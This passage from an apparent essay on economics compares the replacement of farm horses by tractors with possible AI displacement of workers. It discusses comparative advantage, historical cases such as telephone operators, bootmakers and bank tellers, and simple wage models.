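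Olmstead and Rhode put more weight on the market for horses. As tractors spread in the North, horses became cheaper, so other farmers had less reason to switch. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses as trade-ins and shipped them to the South, where few farmers had tractors. But when Manuelli and Seshadri hold horse prices at their 1910 level, their model predicts almost the same spread of tractors, because the purchase price was a small part of the cost of using a horse. Cheap horses may have delayed the switch to tractors in some regions, but wages and tractor quality explain the national timing better.

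The model predicts the number of horses less accurately. It shows a faster decline after 1940 than actually occurred, probably because farmers in the model keep no animal that costs more than it earns.

### Breeders gave up long before the horses were gone

Farmers kept old horses they no longer needed. In 1940, only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Olmstead and Rhode think that many farmers were attached to their animals. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959) reports that the share had risen to 49% by 1956, with most of the meat going to dogs and cats.

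Many of the horses and mules still on farms in 1956 did hardly any work. Csorba, an economist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), used a survey showing that only about a third of farms had any that worked for even one day that year. On two-thirds of those farms, the animals worked for fewer than ten days. The number of horses therefore fell more slowly than the amount of work they did.

Breeders reacted much sooner. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, which sire mules) peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by more than two-thirds by the mid-1920s. Olmstead and Rhode explain the decline with a ratio they call "Dobbin's q", the price of a grown horse divided by the cost of raising one. When the ratio falls below 1, buying a grown horse is cheaper than raising one. They found that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduced foals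 per horse by 7% to 9%.

By the mid-1920s, horses made up 15% to 30% of new investment in farm power, though they still supplied most of the power in use. In 1931, the USDA warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to maintain the population. The average working animal was nine years old in 1923 and over twelve and a half in 1935. Breeding recovered slightly during the Depression, when farmers bought fewer tractors, but fell again afterward.

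The market turned against horses in about ten years, but the existing animals took another three decades to disappear. Someone looking only at the number of horses in 1925 would have missed most of what had happened. Employment figures can mislead in the same way, because an occupation may look healthy for years after employers stop hiring beginners.

### One horse and one tractor

Economists often reply to fears of obsolescence with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if one producer is better at everything, total output is highest when that producer does the work where its advantage is greatest and the other does the work where its disadvantage is smallest. A horse has a comparative advantage too, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses a small example to explain why that isn't enough to prevent its replacement.

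Suppose that in one day a horse can plough 1 acre or carry goods for 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or carry goods for 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both. But each acre ploughed means 10 ton-miles less carrying if the tractor does it, and only 5 if the horse does. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

The farmer has three acres to plough each day and can sell any spare carrying capacity:

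| Arrangement | Ploughing | Carrying left to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor alone | Tractor ploughs 3 acres | 20 ton-miles |
| Horse carries | Tractor ploughs 3 acres | 25 ton-miles |
| Horse ploughs | Horse ploughs 1 acre, tractor 2 | 30 ton-miles |

If the farmer keeps the horse, it should plough. Using it this way adds 10 ton-miles of haulage a day, twice what the horse could carry itself. Whether that is worth the horse's upkeep depends on the price of a ton-mile.

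Suppose anyone can hire a tractor for $4 a day, and competition drives the price of carrying down to 8 cents a ton-mile. The work of a horse that carries 10 ton-miles a day is then worth 80 cents. If its food, stabling and care cost $1 a day, the farmer saves 20 cents a day by getting rid of it. If tractor hire falls to $2 a day, the horse's work is worth only 40 cents, though it carries as much as before.

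The cost of hiring the tractor limits what the horse's work can earn. The horse takes a day to plough an acre and the tractor takes a fifth of a day, so no farmer will pay more for a day of the horse's work than a fifth of the cost of a day's tractor hire. This limit applies even to the work in which the horse has a comparative advantage.

Falling living costs helped horses somewhat. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. But owners still had to pay for shelter, veterinary care and human labour, and labour became much more expensive in the 1940s. People would also gain if AI made food and other goods cheaper, but this would keep them out of poverty only if the cost of living fell at least as fast as their wages.

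### Are people protected because they differ from AI?

Leontief's comparison of workers with horses started a long dispute, and several economists have recently argued that it does not hold for AI. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that people are imperfect substitutes for AI, can use new technology, and will own the machines.

Maxwell Tabarrok calls a machine a perfect substitute for people only if it replaces the same number of them at every task. An AI system that can do every job, but does the work of a thousand programmers and only two economists, doesn't meet this definition. People can then specialise in the tasks where its lead is smallest, and more AI increases the quantity of goods an extra person adds to output.

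The tractor example shows why this is true and why it may not help. Suppose a better tractor can carry 100 ton-miles of goods a day but still ploughs only 5 acres. By ploughing one acre, the horse now frees the tractor for 20 ton-miles of carrying instead of 10, so its contribution in ton-miles has doubled. But if the tractor costs $4 a day, competition cuts the price of carrying from 8 cents to 4 cents a ton-mile, and the horse's contribution is still worth 80 cents. Tabarrok accepts that prices can fall by more than productivity rises, and thinks this is part of what happened to horses.

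He also thinks that horses lacked the protection people have, because engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every task. But for decades, tractors were much better than horses at ploughing and useless for cultivating. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the services of tractors and horses, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in relative cost, was about 5.5. For perfect substitutes, it is infinite. At 5.5, a doubling in the relative cost of horses reduces their use relative to tractors by a factor of about 45. Tabarrok puts the elasticity between workers with and without much education at just under 2. At 2, a doubling in the relative cost of one group reduces its relative use by a factor of four.

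Horses therefore disappeared from farm work even though they were imperfect substitutes for tractors. If the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is closer to 2, people have more protection than horses had, but nobody knows what it will be. It could also change, because engineers can extend a machine to tasks it does badly, as they did with the tractor. Tabarrok acknowledges that his argument could fail if robots improve rapidly while AI's reasoning stagnates. That would remove much of the difference between what machines and people do well.

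### Can people use the machines?

Although food has become so cheap, farmers still earn a good living, and Tabarrok thinks this is because they can drive tractors, unlike horses. New technology and more equipment have raised human wages for two centuries, and he expects AI to bring both faster.

But new technology also helped horses, as long as it required them. Canals multiplied the weight one horse could move, and breeders steadily produced heavier and stronger farm horses. The gains stopped when new machines could work without horses. Whether AI raises wages as tractors raised farmers' earnings depends on how much of the new equipment will need a person to run it.

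In the discussion below *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, its author sketches a model of this. Goods can come from people working with equipment, or from equipment that works alone:

output = A_h × L^a × K_h^(1−a) + A_r × K_r

L is the number of workers, K_h is the equipment they use and K_r is the equipment that needs no workers. A_h and A_r measure how productive each method is, and a is usually taken to be two-thirds. Investors put their money wherever it earns more, so as automated production improves, they provide less equipment for each worker. The wage is then proportional to

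A_h × (A_h/A_r)^((1−a)/a)

When a is two-thirds, better tools for people raise wages and better automation lowers them. For wages to stay level, tools for people have to improve a third as fast as automation. If tools for people improve by 2% a year and automation improves by 10%, wages fall by about 2% a year, which would halve them in 35 years. If tools for people improve by 4% a year instead, wages rise by about 1% a year.

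The model is deliberately pessimistic, since the two methods make the same goods and people have no speciality of their own. Even so, wages fall only when automation improves more than three times as fast as the tools people use. Tabarrok's argument therefore needs evidence about these two rates of progress, but the long history of rising wages mostly comes from periods when machines still needed operators.

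People can also become less productive as their surroundings change. One commenter on the same essay suggests that horses became less useful in towns once roads were rebuilt for cars and shops had nowhere to tie up a horse. Similarly, a person whose job is mostly communicating with colleagues might do it less well if most of those colleagues were AI systems.

### Who owns the machines, and what will they buy?

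Unlike horses, which never owned tractors or spent the money tractors saved, people own the AI companies and data centres. The income from automation will therefore go to people, and Tabarrok expects them to spend much of it on things that other people make. He thinks spending tends to shift to whatever is hardest to automate. For example, Google does a great deal of research almost for free, and people have spent the savings on restaurants and healthcare.

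Owning machines protects a person from poverty, but it doesn't make that person's work worth buying. A shareholder could live well after losing a job to AI, while someone with no savings would depend on wages or public support. On average, the people most likely to need their wages own the fewest shares. Ownership therefore weakens the comparison with horses much more for people as a whole than for a typical worker. For workers without capital, any benefit depends on what the owners buy.

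In *You are not a horse* (2026), an essay based on his working paper, the economist Brian Albrecht says that demand for human work collapses only if none of the money people spend pays for labour anywhere along the supply chain. Buying a cup of coffee helps pay the barista, the roaster, the lorry driver and the farmer. Total demand for labour depends on how much people spend, how much of that goes to activities that employ people, and how much human work those activities contain. If AI makes one thing cheaper, buyers may spend some of the money they save on work that people do.

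To show how extreme a collapse would have to be, Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy so completely that it pays nothing to workers. The other 15% of spending goes to things such as surgery, care for the elderly and live performance, where labour accounts for at least 30% of the value. Labour's share of income, S, is then at least

S ≥ 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

or 4.5%. The arithmetic is correct, but both numbers are assumptions. If only 5% of spending went to such activities, and labour made up a tenth of their value, the minimum would be 0.5%. The calculation proves that labour's share stays above zero as long as people buy something with human work in it, and says nothing about how much they will buy.

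A total collapse in demand is also too strict a test, because demand for horses never reached zero. At the start of 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses, nearly all for recreation, which was about a fifth of the number of horses and mules in 1920. "Humans become horses" can therefore describe something terrible for workers even if some products still use human labour.

Albrecht stresses that a smaller share of a larger economy can still be worth more. If labour now receives about 60% of income and its share falls to 4.5%, the economy must grow about thirteenfold for total pay to stay the same. That requires growth of 7% a year over forty years, roughly the time in which farm horses disappeared, or 30% a year over ten years. The speed of the change therefore matters as much as the final share. Even if total pay did not fall, a few surgeons and musicians could receive most of it.

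He cites the past as evidence that consumers will keep spending money on human work. In 1929, most American consumer spending went to physical goods. About two-thirds now goes to services, where workers receive more of each dollar. Workers receive 67% of the value added in the industries that buy the most software, compared with 55% in the industries that buy the least. This is good evidence against the idea that digital tools automatically displace workers. But much of that software was made for office workers to use, so industries with many of them bought a lot of it. An AI system that does the office work itself might have the opposite effect.

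For most of the nineteenth century, horses that lost work to machines found other work, contrary to Albrecht's further claim that horses, unlike people, had nowhere else to go. They moved from coaches to station carts, and their numbers grew until a machine could do nearly all the available jobs. One would therefore expect workers to have found new jobs after each earlier invention, whether a general substitute is still to come or never arrives.

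### Will richer people pay for human work?

The economist Philip Trammell doubts that people will keep spending a large share of their income on human work. Albrecht, who considers this the best case against his own view, summarises the argument using Coca-Cola. The original drink once had half of the American soda market. Its share fell below 20% after Diet Coke, Cherry Coke, energy drinks and sparkling water arrived, although many people still liked the original. Similarly, AI could keep inventing new products that compete with human ones.

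Suppose people divide their spending equally among ten products, five of which depend on human work. Human work then gets half of the money. If AI adds forty products that people like just as much, the share going to human work falls to a tenth, even if people like the original five as much as ever. However, if total spending also grows tenfold, spending on the five human products doubles. Trammell's argument gives a good reason to expect a falling share, but wages could still rise if the economy grew fast enough.

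He also points out that enjoying human services takes time. People who spend an evening at a concert can't spend it on whatever AI offers, so they give up more by going as the alternatives improve. Rich people may prefer to spend their money on other scarce things, such as land by the sea, or may invest a growing part of their income in machines. All of these would reduce workers' share of income, even if people still valued human company.

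Alex Imas, another economist, expects the opposite. According to Albrecht, Imas argues that when AI makes ordinary goods cheap, richer people will spend more on "relational" goods, whose value depends partly on the person who provides them. In one study Albrecht cites, rising incomes account for more than 75% of the historical move from farming to manufacturing to services, and changing prices account for the rest. If people buy services because they are richer, and not just because prices have changed, cheap AI products won't necessarily draw them away from those services.

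But almost every service people bought in the past involved a human worker, because there was no other way to supply it, so spending data can't show whether people wanted medical care or specifically a human doctor. Someone who pays more for an accurate diagnosis as their income rises may be happy to get it from a machine.

In experiments, buyers were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that other people could not buy an identical one. For art, exclusivity added 44% to the value of works by people and 21% to the value of works by AI. This suggests that people see human work as harder to copy and value it more for that reason. But a preference about art may not extend to accountancy or warehouse work, where the customer never meets the worker.

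Imas's idea has already worked for horses on a small scale. American farms had more horses in 1999 than in 1960, because people enjoyed riding and could afford to keep them. An engine can't replace the horse in a horse race or on a pony ride. But the demand for horses for riding and racing never came close to making up for the lost demand for their pulling power, and workers would need the demand for human company and human-made things to be far larger.

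## What happened to workers in earlier automation shifts?

Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, and on the whole workers have fared better than horses. Economists explain the outcomes with three effects. In displacement, machines take over tasks that people did. In reinstatement, new tasks appear for people. The scale effect is the rise in demand when something gets cheaper, which kept horses busy when canals lowered the price of transport. An occupation shrinks when displacement outweighs the other two effects. Even if the number of jobs holds steady, the people who first held them can do badly, so it helps to track individual workers as well as totals.

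### Telephone operators

Leontief imagined a telephone exchange that lost all its operators over five or ten years. A real American exchange switched to machines in a few minutes, but the country as a whole took almost sixty years.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied both the telephone operators who lost their jobs to automation and the young women who would later have become operators. Operators connected each local call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 they made up about 4% of the nearly three million young, white, American-born women who had jobs, and AT&T was the largest employer in the United States.

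Inventors had built an automatic exchange by the early 1890s. The caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to the right line. AT&T, the biggest telephone company, began experimenting with the equipment in 1902 but found that it cost more and performed worse than operators. Operators became more expensive as the network grew, because each new subscriber could call all the existing ones. In 1917, about 25 years after the first automatic exchange, AT&T's engineers began recommending machines for large cities.

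A local company then needed two or three years to prepare an exchange, since it had to get approval from regulators, hand out dial telephones and print new directories. On the day of the switch, engineers cut the wires from the switchboard and connected them to the machines. The number of young women working as operators in that city fell by 50% to 80% at once. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, but this more complex work went mostly to older, experienced women.

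Similar cities switched to dial telephones many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939. Across AT&T's network, 32% of telephones had dials by 1930, 60% by 1940 and all by 1978. The Depression slowed the spread, and wartime copper shortages stopped it for several years.

To find out what became of the operators, Feigenbaum and Gross traced individual women from one census to the next. Most women changed their surname when they married, so the researchers relied on family trees that genealogists had compiled. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that didn't, and with other working women of similar age in the same neighbourhoods. The table gives the effect of a switch by the time of the next census, in percentage points:

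| Age at first census | Chance of still being an operator | Chance of working at all |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 20 | −5 | −3 to −4 |
| 21 to 25 | −7 to −8 | about −3 |
| 26 and over | −12 to −14 | −7 to −8 |

The estimates of whether operators were still working are much less certain for the younger women than for those over 25. Many women then left paid work when they married, so most of the younger operators would have left within ten years anyway. The older ones were more likely to have made a career of the job, and they lost the most. Women who kept working ended up in occupations that paid about 5% less, on average, than those of operators in cities that had not switched.

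A survey by the US Women's Bureau, published in 1933, covered 78 telephone operators who lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, including shops, offices and factories. The other 27 had neither kind of job. Many of those who found work had spent time unemployed and earned less than before.

The young women who came of age after the switch did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in their employment rate, though the estimate is imprecise and they can only just rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by about 1.5 percentage points, while the share of typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Women in their early twenties often went into secretarial work at similar pay, while teenagers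 were more likely to work in restaurants, which paid less.

Reinstatement explains this recovery better than the scale effect, which explains little because the dial created almost no other jobs for young women in the telephone industry. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which suggests that firms found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Fewer such jobs appeared in manufacturing cities and in places where the Depression had weakened demand. Average wages for young women did not fall measurably, but the data can't rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

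### Victorian bootmakers

Bootmaking in England changed far more slowly, and most of the people already in the trade stayed in it. *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond, 2024) used the job descriptions of 180 million people in British censuses from 1851 to 1911 to work out which tasks they did. Most earlier statistics on the industry would have grouped a village craftsman with a factory machinist.

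About 220,000 people made boots in England in 1851, roughly one worker in thirty. In the late 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather, and workers with machines could produce more than four times as much as those using the old methods, according to Platypus Economics, a newsletter that describes Vipond's research. Stitching was now faster than the other stages of production, so manufacturers looked for ways to speed those up too. In at least one district, thousands of bootmakers went on strike for more than a year to stop the machines.

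In 1911 the industry still had about 213,000 workers. The total had stayed steady, but Vipond found that 152,000 craft jobs, about two-thirds of the original number, had disappeared and 144,000 new jobs had appeared. Riveters, machine operators, foremen and clerks replaced the cordwainers and closers who had made boots by hand. Displacement was very large, but the scale effect kept up demand for bootmakers' labour, and reinstatement changed what they did. England's population roughly doubled over those sixty years, so bootmaking's share of all work fell.

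Vipond also followed individuals between censuses and found that craftsmen already in the trade, particularly men, rarely lost their place in it. The craft shrank because young men stopped joining. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), which summarizes her later paper, attributes this to slow adoption and lasting demand for handmade boots, which protected existing workers while closing the trade to newcomers.

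The new jobs were also in different places. Craft jobs disappeared in every English county, but Northamptonshire and Leicestershire gained nearly half the factory jobs. A bootmaker's son elsewhere in England might have had to move across the country to work in his father's industry.

### Why did weaving jobs grow before they disappeared?

In American cotton mills, the scale effect was strong enough to increase employment for generations, then it faded. The economist James Bessen explains both with a short model in Bessen (2018), *AI and Jobs*. Let A be the amount of cloth one worker can make, p the price of cloth and D(p) the amount people buy at that price. The number of workers needed is

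L = D(p) / A

If mills compete, the price falls in step with the labour needed for each yard. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. For a small improvement in technology,

percentage change in jobs ≈ (ε − 1) × percentage change in output per worker

When output per worker rises, employment grows if the price elasticity of demand (ε) is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Bessen estimates that the elasticity for cotton was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. A 10% rise in output per worker would increase jobs by about 11% at the 1810 elasticity and reduce them by about 9% at the 1995 elasticity.

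American manufacturers introduced the power loom in 1814. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry needed roughly three times as many workers. The Gipster (2013), a blog summarising an earlier argument by Bessen, instead reports that the number of textile jobs quadrupled, even though machines eliminated 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth.

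Demand eventually became saturated. Someone who owns one set of clothes will buy a second when cloth becomes cheap, and perhaps curtains after that, but someone with full wardrobes and curtains at every window buys little more at any price. Bessen found the same pattern in steel and cars:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Later elasticity | Production jobs in 1958 | Production jobs in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
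| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | over 300,000 | 16,000 |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | over 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | – | – |

The textile job figures include cloth made from man-made fibres. Imports caused some of the losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing employment since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

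His model fits the history of consumption very closely, but a flexible curve will usually fit a long, smooth trend, so the fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The three industries also all became enormous, so the sample leaves out any industry whose customers never wanted much more of its product. The model is most useful for explaining why the same kind of technical progress, at a steady pace, can add jobs for a century and then remove them. Employment in the car industry peaked nearly a hundred years after employment in textiles, so nobody could have used the progress of the machines alone to predict when either would decline.

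Bessen also assumes that machines make each worker more productive without replacing workers completely. When a machine does the whole task, higher sales don't preserve the job. Americans made far more local telephone calls after dial telephones arrived, but those calls needed no operator.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

The American bank teller is a popular example of a worker who survived automation. Cash machines spread from the 1970s and took over handing out money, so each branch needed fewer tellers. But this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more. As The Gipster reports, the total number of tellers went up.

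Suppose each branch of a bank needed 20 tellers before it had cash machines and 13 afterwards. The bank would have to open 54% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. The scale effect can lead to that many new branches while many towns still have none, but the bank eventually runs out of places where another branch would be profitable.

The number of tellers stopped growing and has fallen substantially since about 2010, as customers have done more of their banking on phones and computers and banks have closed branches. Cash machines had replaced one of a teller's tasks, but people still had reasons to visit a branch until online banking removed many of those reasons. Anyone judging by employment figures in 2005 would have concluded that tellers were safe from automation, just as anyone judging by the growing number of farm horses in 1910 would have concluded that horses were.

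### Hand spinners

The worst outcome among the well-studied cases came before any of these. Until the late eighteenth century, people in Britain, mostly women working at home, spun wool, cotton and flax into yarn by hand. By 1770, spinning employed about 8% of the population, or some 700,000 people, according to Past & Present's *A Historical Episode of Job Destroying Technology*, which summarises research by the historian Benjamin Schneider. Another historian, Craig Muldrew, has suggested that the share in England was 10%.

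Inventors introduced spinning machines in the 1760s and 1770s. Schneider's *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* draws on more than 200 written descriptions of what followed, because no census had yet counted the spinners. The factory districts did not create enough jobs to replace the work spinners had lost, and widespread unemployment and underemployment lasted at least into the 1830s.

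Demand for yarn grew enormously, so the scale effect did operate, but it created jobs in factories, often far from the cottages where women had spun. A woman who depended on spinning in 1780 could easily have died before her village recovered. She was more exposed than the Victorian bootmaker because lasting demand for handwork protected her far less, and because spinning was such a large part of the economy that other employers could not absorb everyone who lost that work.

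The economic historian Robert Allen argues that British workers in general gained little during these decades. He estimates that output per worker grew much faster than real wages until about 1840, when wages began to catch up. Rapid population growth and many years of war with France also affected wages, and historians disagree about how to measure the cost of living. But if Allen is right, someone who started work in 1790 could have worked an entire career before ordinary wages reflected much of the new technology's benefit.

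### What do national figures add?

Case studies can't show how often such upheavals occur, so *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) measures how much the mix of occupations in the United States has changed since 1880. Farming's share of workers fell from more than 40% in 1880 to about 3% by 1970, or around 4 percentage points a decade. The blue-collar share stayed near 40% until 1960, then fell at about the same rate to 20% by 2010.

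Deming and colleagues found that 1940 to 1970 was especially disruptive, as farm jobs continued to disappear and office jobs multiplied. The calmest period was 1990 to 2017, even though many people believed at the time that computers were transforming work at record speed. *False Alarmism* (2017), a report from ITIF, an American think tank that favours faster innovation, similarly found, using its own measure, that the turnover of occupations was at a historic low. Deming and colleagues see signs of faster change since the pandemic, but they don't know whether it will last.

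Even very good technologies took decades to change employment. Steam-powered threshing made the work over a hundred times as productive, yet it took half a century to spread across American farms. Twenty years after Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and by the early 1920s factories had electrified only half their capacity. Steam-powered factories arranged their machines around heavy central driveshafts, so owners had to reorganise production to get the full benefit of electricity.

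These totals probably understate what workers went through, because they divide all work into a few dozen groups at most. If all English bootmakers were counted as one group, the figures would show a loss of 7,000 jobs between 1851 and 1911, instead of 152,000 lost and 144,000 gained. A telephone operator who became a typist would likewise still be counted as an office worker. National figures are good evidence that whole sectors change slowly, but not that individual jobs are secure.

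New job titles provide evidence of reinstatement. Deming and colleagues describe research by David Autor and co-authors, who linked patents to the new job titles that US census officials recorded from 1940 onward. What Autor's team calls augmentation innovations made workers more productive, expanded the tasks they did and increased employment, while automation innovations reduced it. From 1940 to 1980, production workers faced mostly automation, and their employment fell. Clerks and other office staff benefited from augmentation, and their employment rose. New work therefore often appeared in different occupations from those that had lost work, and displaced factory workers were seldom the best candidates for office jobs.

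More recent automation also shows little sign of a sudden break. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They found that the average level did not change significantly. The job characteristics that best predicted automation also stayed the same, and most were mundane. The strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment set the pace of work. 25 such characteristics explained over half of the variation in automation between jobs, whereas measures that other researchers had designed to predict future automation explained much less.

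However, the experts may have raised their standards over the twenty years. A job that seemed highly automated in 1999 might have seemed only moderately automated in 2019, and Hanson concedes in Overcoming Bias' *Automation* that automation could then have increased greatly without appearing in the data. Scholl and Hanson also found that increases in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment, and concluded that workers have little to fear even if a revolution comes. That conclusion doesn't follow, because jobs had twenty years to absorb the small changes they studied, and a large change over two years could affect workers differently.

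### How much time do workers need?

An occupation can shrink without anyone losing a job, provided it shrinks no faster than people leave it. If its members are spread evenly over a working life of 45 years, about 2.2% of them retire each year. Some of the declines described above were slower than that, and others much faster:

| Work | Fall in jobs | Period | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
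| Craft bootmaking in England | two-thirds | 1851 to 1911 | 1.8% |
| American retail sales | 25% | 2013 to 2023 | 2.8% |
| American steel production | 80% | 1958 to 2011 | 3.0% |
| American textile production | 95% | 1958 to 2011 | 5.4% |
| Young operators in a city that adopted the dial | 50% to 80% | at once | – |

The retail figure comes from Deming and colleagues. Retirement alone could explain the decline of craft bootmaking, which fits Vipond's finding that few men had to leave. Textile employment shrank more than twice as fast as retirement alone could explain. Some workers always leave for other reasons, so a fall of 3% a year may require few dismissals. But the averages hide bad years, and when a mill closes, all its workers lose their jobs at once.

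Telephone operators left their jobs unusually often, at rates of up to 40% a year. At the top rate, if AT&T had stopped hiring and everyone had been equally likely to leave, ordinary departures would have cut the workforce by 78% in three years, close to the largest reductions that the machines caused. But each exchange needed its operators until the minute it switched to machines, so high turnover could not make the change gradual. It did limit the number of women who lost a long career.

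Economists have better records of workers who lost jobs to Chinese imports than of workers who lost jobs to machines. The causes differ, but in both cases someone whose factory closes has to find new work. *Places versus People* (2026) brings together studies from the United States, Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom, all of which found that earnings grew more slowly for workers in the affected industries than for comparable workers elsewhere. The affected workers changed employers and industries more often, but few people, on balance, moved away from the affected areas.

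The affected American areas did eventually regain employment, though largely with other workers. According to NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*, former manufacturing workers moving into other sectors accounted for only 14% of the fall in manufacturing jobs and 6% of the growth in other jobs. Most of the recovery came from immigrants and from young adults who were too young to work when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Employment in a town could therefore recover in fifteen or twenty years even if its former factory workers did not.

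The same difference appears among the telephone operators. A sixteen-year-old whose city had just installed dials only had to apply for a different first job. A thirty-five-year-old operator had to give up skills and seniority that other employers didn't value, and ten years later she was less likely to be working. New entrants can adjust within a few years if there are other jobs to choose from, but an experienced worker may never fully make up the loss. Employment rates for each new generation are reassuring partly because they leave out the older workers.

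Moving to another occupation doesn't always restore a worker's income either. *Political Machinery* (2018), a study of automation and voting, reports that many Americans who lost routine, middle-income work took low-paid service jobs, while others stopped working. In *Automation and jobs*, Bessen says he thinks these moves between industries and skills are a bigger problem for governments than mass unemployment.

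### How often was the change sudden?

How sudden automation looked depended mainly on whether one watched a workplace, an occupation or the whole economy:

| Case | How long the machines took to spread | Fastest change | Slower change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | About 60 years | Most young operators in a city, at once | The national network, 1910s to 1978 |
| English bootmakers | At least 50 years | Few sudden losses for men in the trade | Two-thirds of craft jobs in 60 years |
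| American textile workers | From 1814 onward | Not clear from national totals | A century of growth before the losses |
| American bank tellers | Several decades | Closures of individual branches | Growth, then decline after about 2010 |
| British hand spinners | From the 1760s onward | Poorly recorded | Lack of work into at least the 1830s |

Only the telephone exchange is a clear case of a sudden change that affected an entire group of workers in one place. None of these occupations collapsed nationally within a few years, and any transformation of employment across the whole economy took decades. National change was often slow because employers adopted the machines at different times, as Lawrence and Lowell did, even though some local changes were very fast.

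Five cases are too few to establish how often sudden displacement happens, and they weren't chosen at random. Researchers can follow telephone operators because the census gave them their own occupation code and newspapers reported the day each city switched to automatic dialing. They know much less about hand spinners, who were mostly women and children, worked at home and lived before the first census. If the workers with the poorest records also tended to suffer most, the best-documented cases make automation look gentler than it was.

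The choice of examples can also make automation look more disruptive than it usually is. Writers on automation remember the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines, but forget trades that changed without riots. Feigenbaum and Gross chose to study telephone operators partly because their work was automated abruptly, and they think operators disappeared faster than most workers at risk today would. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, say that most economists and technologists who cite history know little about past episodes, while historians have rarely joined the debate.

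Counting sudden changes properly would require a list of every occupation that existed before the machines arrived, including those that vanished early and left few records. Vipond (2020) pointed out in *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* that nobody had measured how many British workers the new machines put out of work during industrialisation. Her census data cover every industry from 1851 to 1911 and could support such a count for those years, but her thesis applies them only to bootmaking.

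## Has AI already replaced human work suddenly anywhere?

Jones's own job is the clearest reported case. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff at Anthropic were answering about 4,000 technical questions a month from new colleagues. Six months after Claude began to answer some of them, staff were getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month. Conffab's *Horses* (2025), a page about the talk, describes a chart on which Claude's answers rise sharply from October 2024 and outnumber the human ones by early 2025.

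Staff had once answered every question. They now answered about 800 a month, fewer than 3% of the total, and that number had fallen by almost a quarter a month on average. Among the earlier cases with good records, only the telephone exchanges replaced people faster.

People also asked many more questions when answers became easier to get. The total rose from 4,000 to nearly 31,000 a month, so about nine in ten of Claude's answers were to questions that people had not been asking staff. Some of that growth may come from people asking smaller questions, because someone who would save up three for a busy colleague can ask Claude each one right away. The scale effect was very large, but Claude did all the extra work, just as machines handled all the extra local calls after the dial telephone arrived.

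Anthropic is an unusual test case because its staff knew Claude well and had strong reasons to try it. The figures are self-reported and don't measure the quality of the answers they count. Jones also kept his job because the company still had other work for him.

What AI can do, how much work people give it, and how many people have paid work can change at different speeds. In Jones's case, Claude's ability and use both rose quickly, while his employment didn't change.

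### Can better AI help workers first and harm them later?

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, use a short model to explain how the same technology could raise demand for workers for a time and then reduce it. They imagine n freelancers who all sell the same service. AI can complete a share a of the tasks in each job, where a runs from 0 to 1. A job that would cost a freelancer c in time and effort without AI costs (1 − a)c with it. But as AI improves, more clients do the work themselves, so the demand for freelancers, S(a), falls. The price of a job is

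p = S(a) − b × (total number of jobs)

where b is the amount by which each extra job lowers the price. When the freelancers compete, each one ends up doing

q = (S(a) − (1 − a)c) / (b(n + 1))

jobs and earning a profit of bq². An improvement in AI helps them as long as it cuts their costs by more than it cuts demand. The two effects balance at a level a*, where

S′(a*) + c = 0

and S′ is the slope of the demand curve. Qiao and colleagues assume that demand falls slowly at first and faster later, because clients learn from one another and firms build special software for the work. With that assumption there is only one such level, and once AI has passed it, every further improvement harms the freelancers.

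Suppose nine freelancers compete, a job costs each of them $40 without AI, each extra job lowers the price by $1, and S(a) = 100 − 80a².

| Share of tasks AI can do | Price of a job | Cost to the freelancer | Jobs each | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $46.00 | $40 | 6 | $36.00 |
| 25% | $36.50 | $30 | 6.5 | $42.25 |
| 50% | $26.00 | $20 | 6 | $36.00 |
| 75% | $14.50 | $10 | 4.5 | $20.25 |
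| 100% | $2.00 | $0 | 2 | $4.00 |

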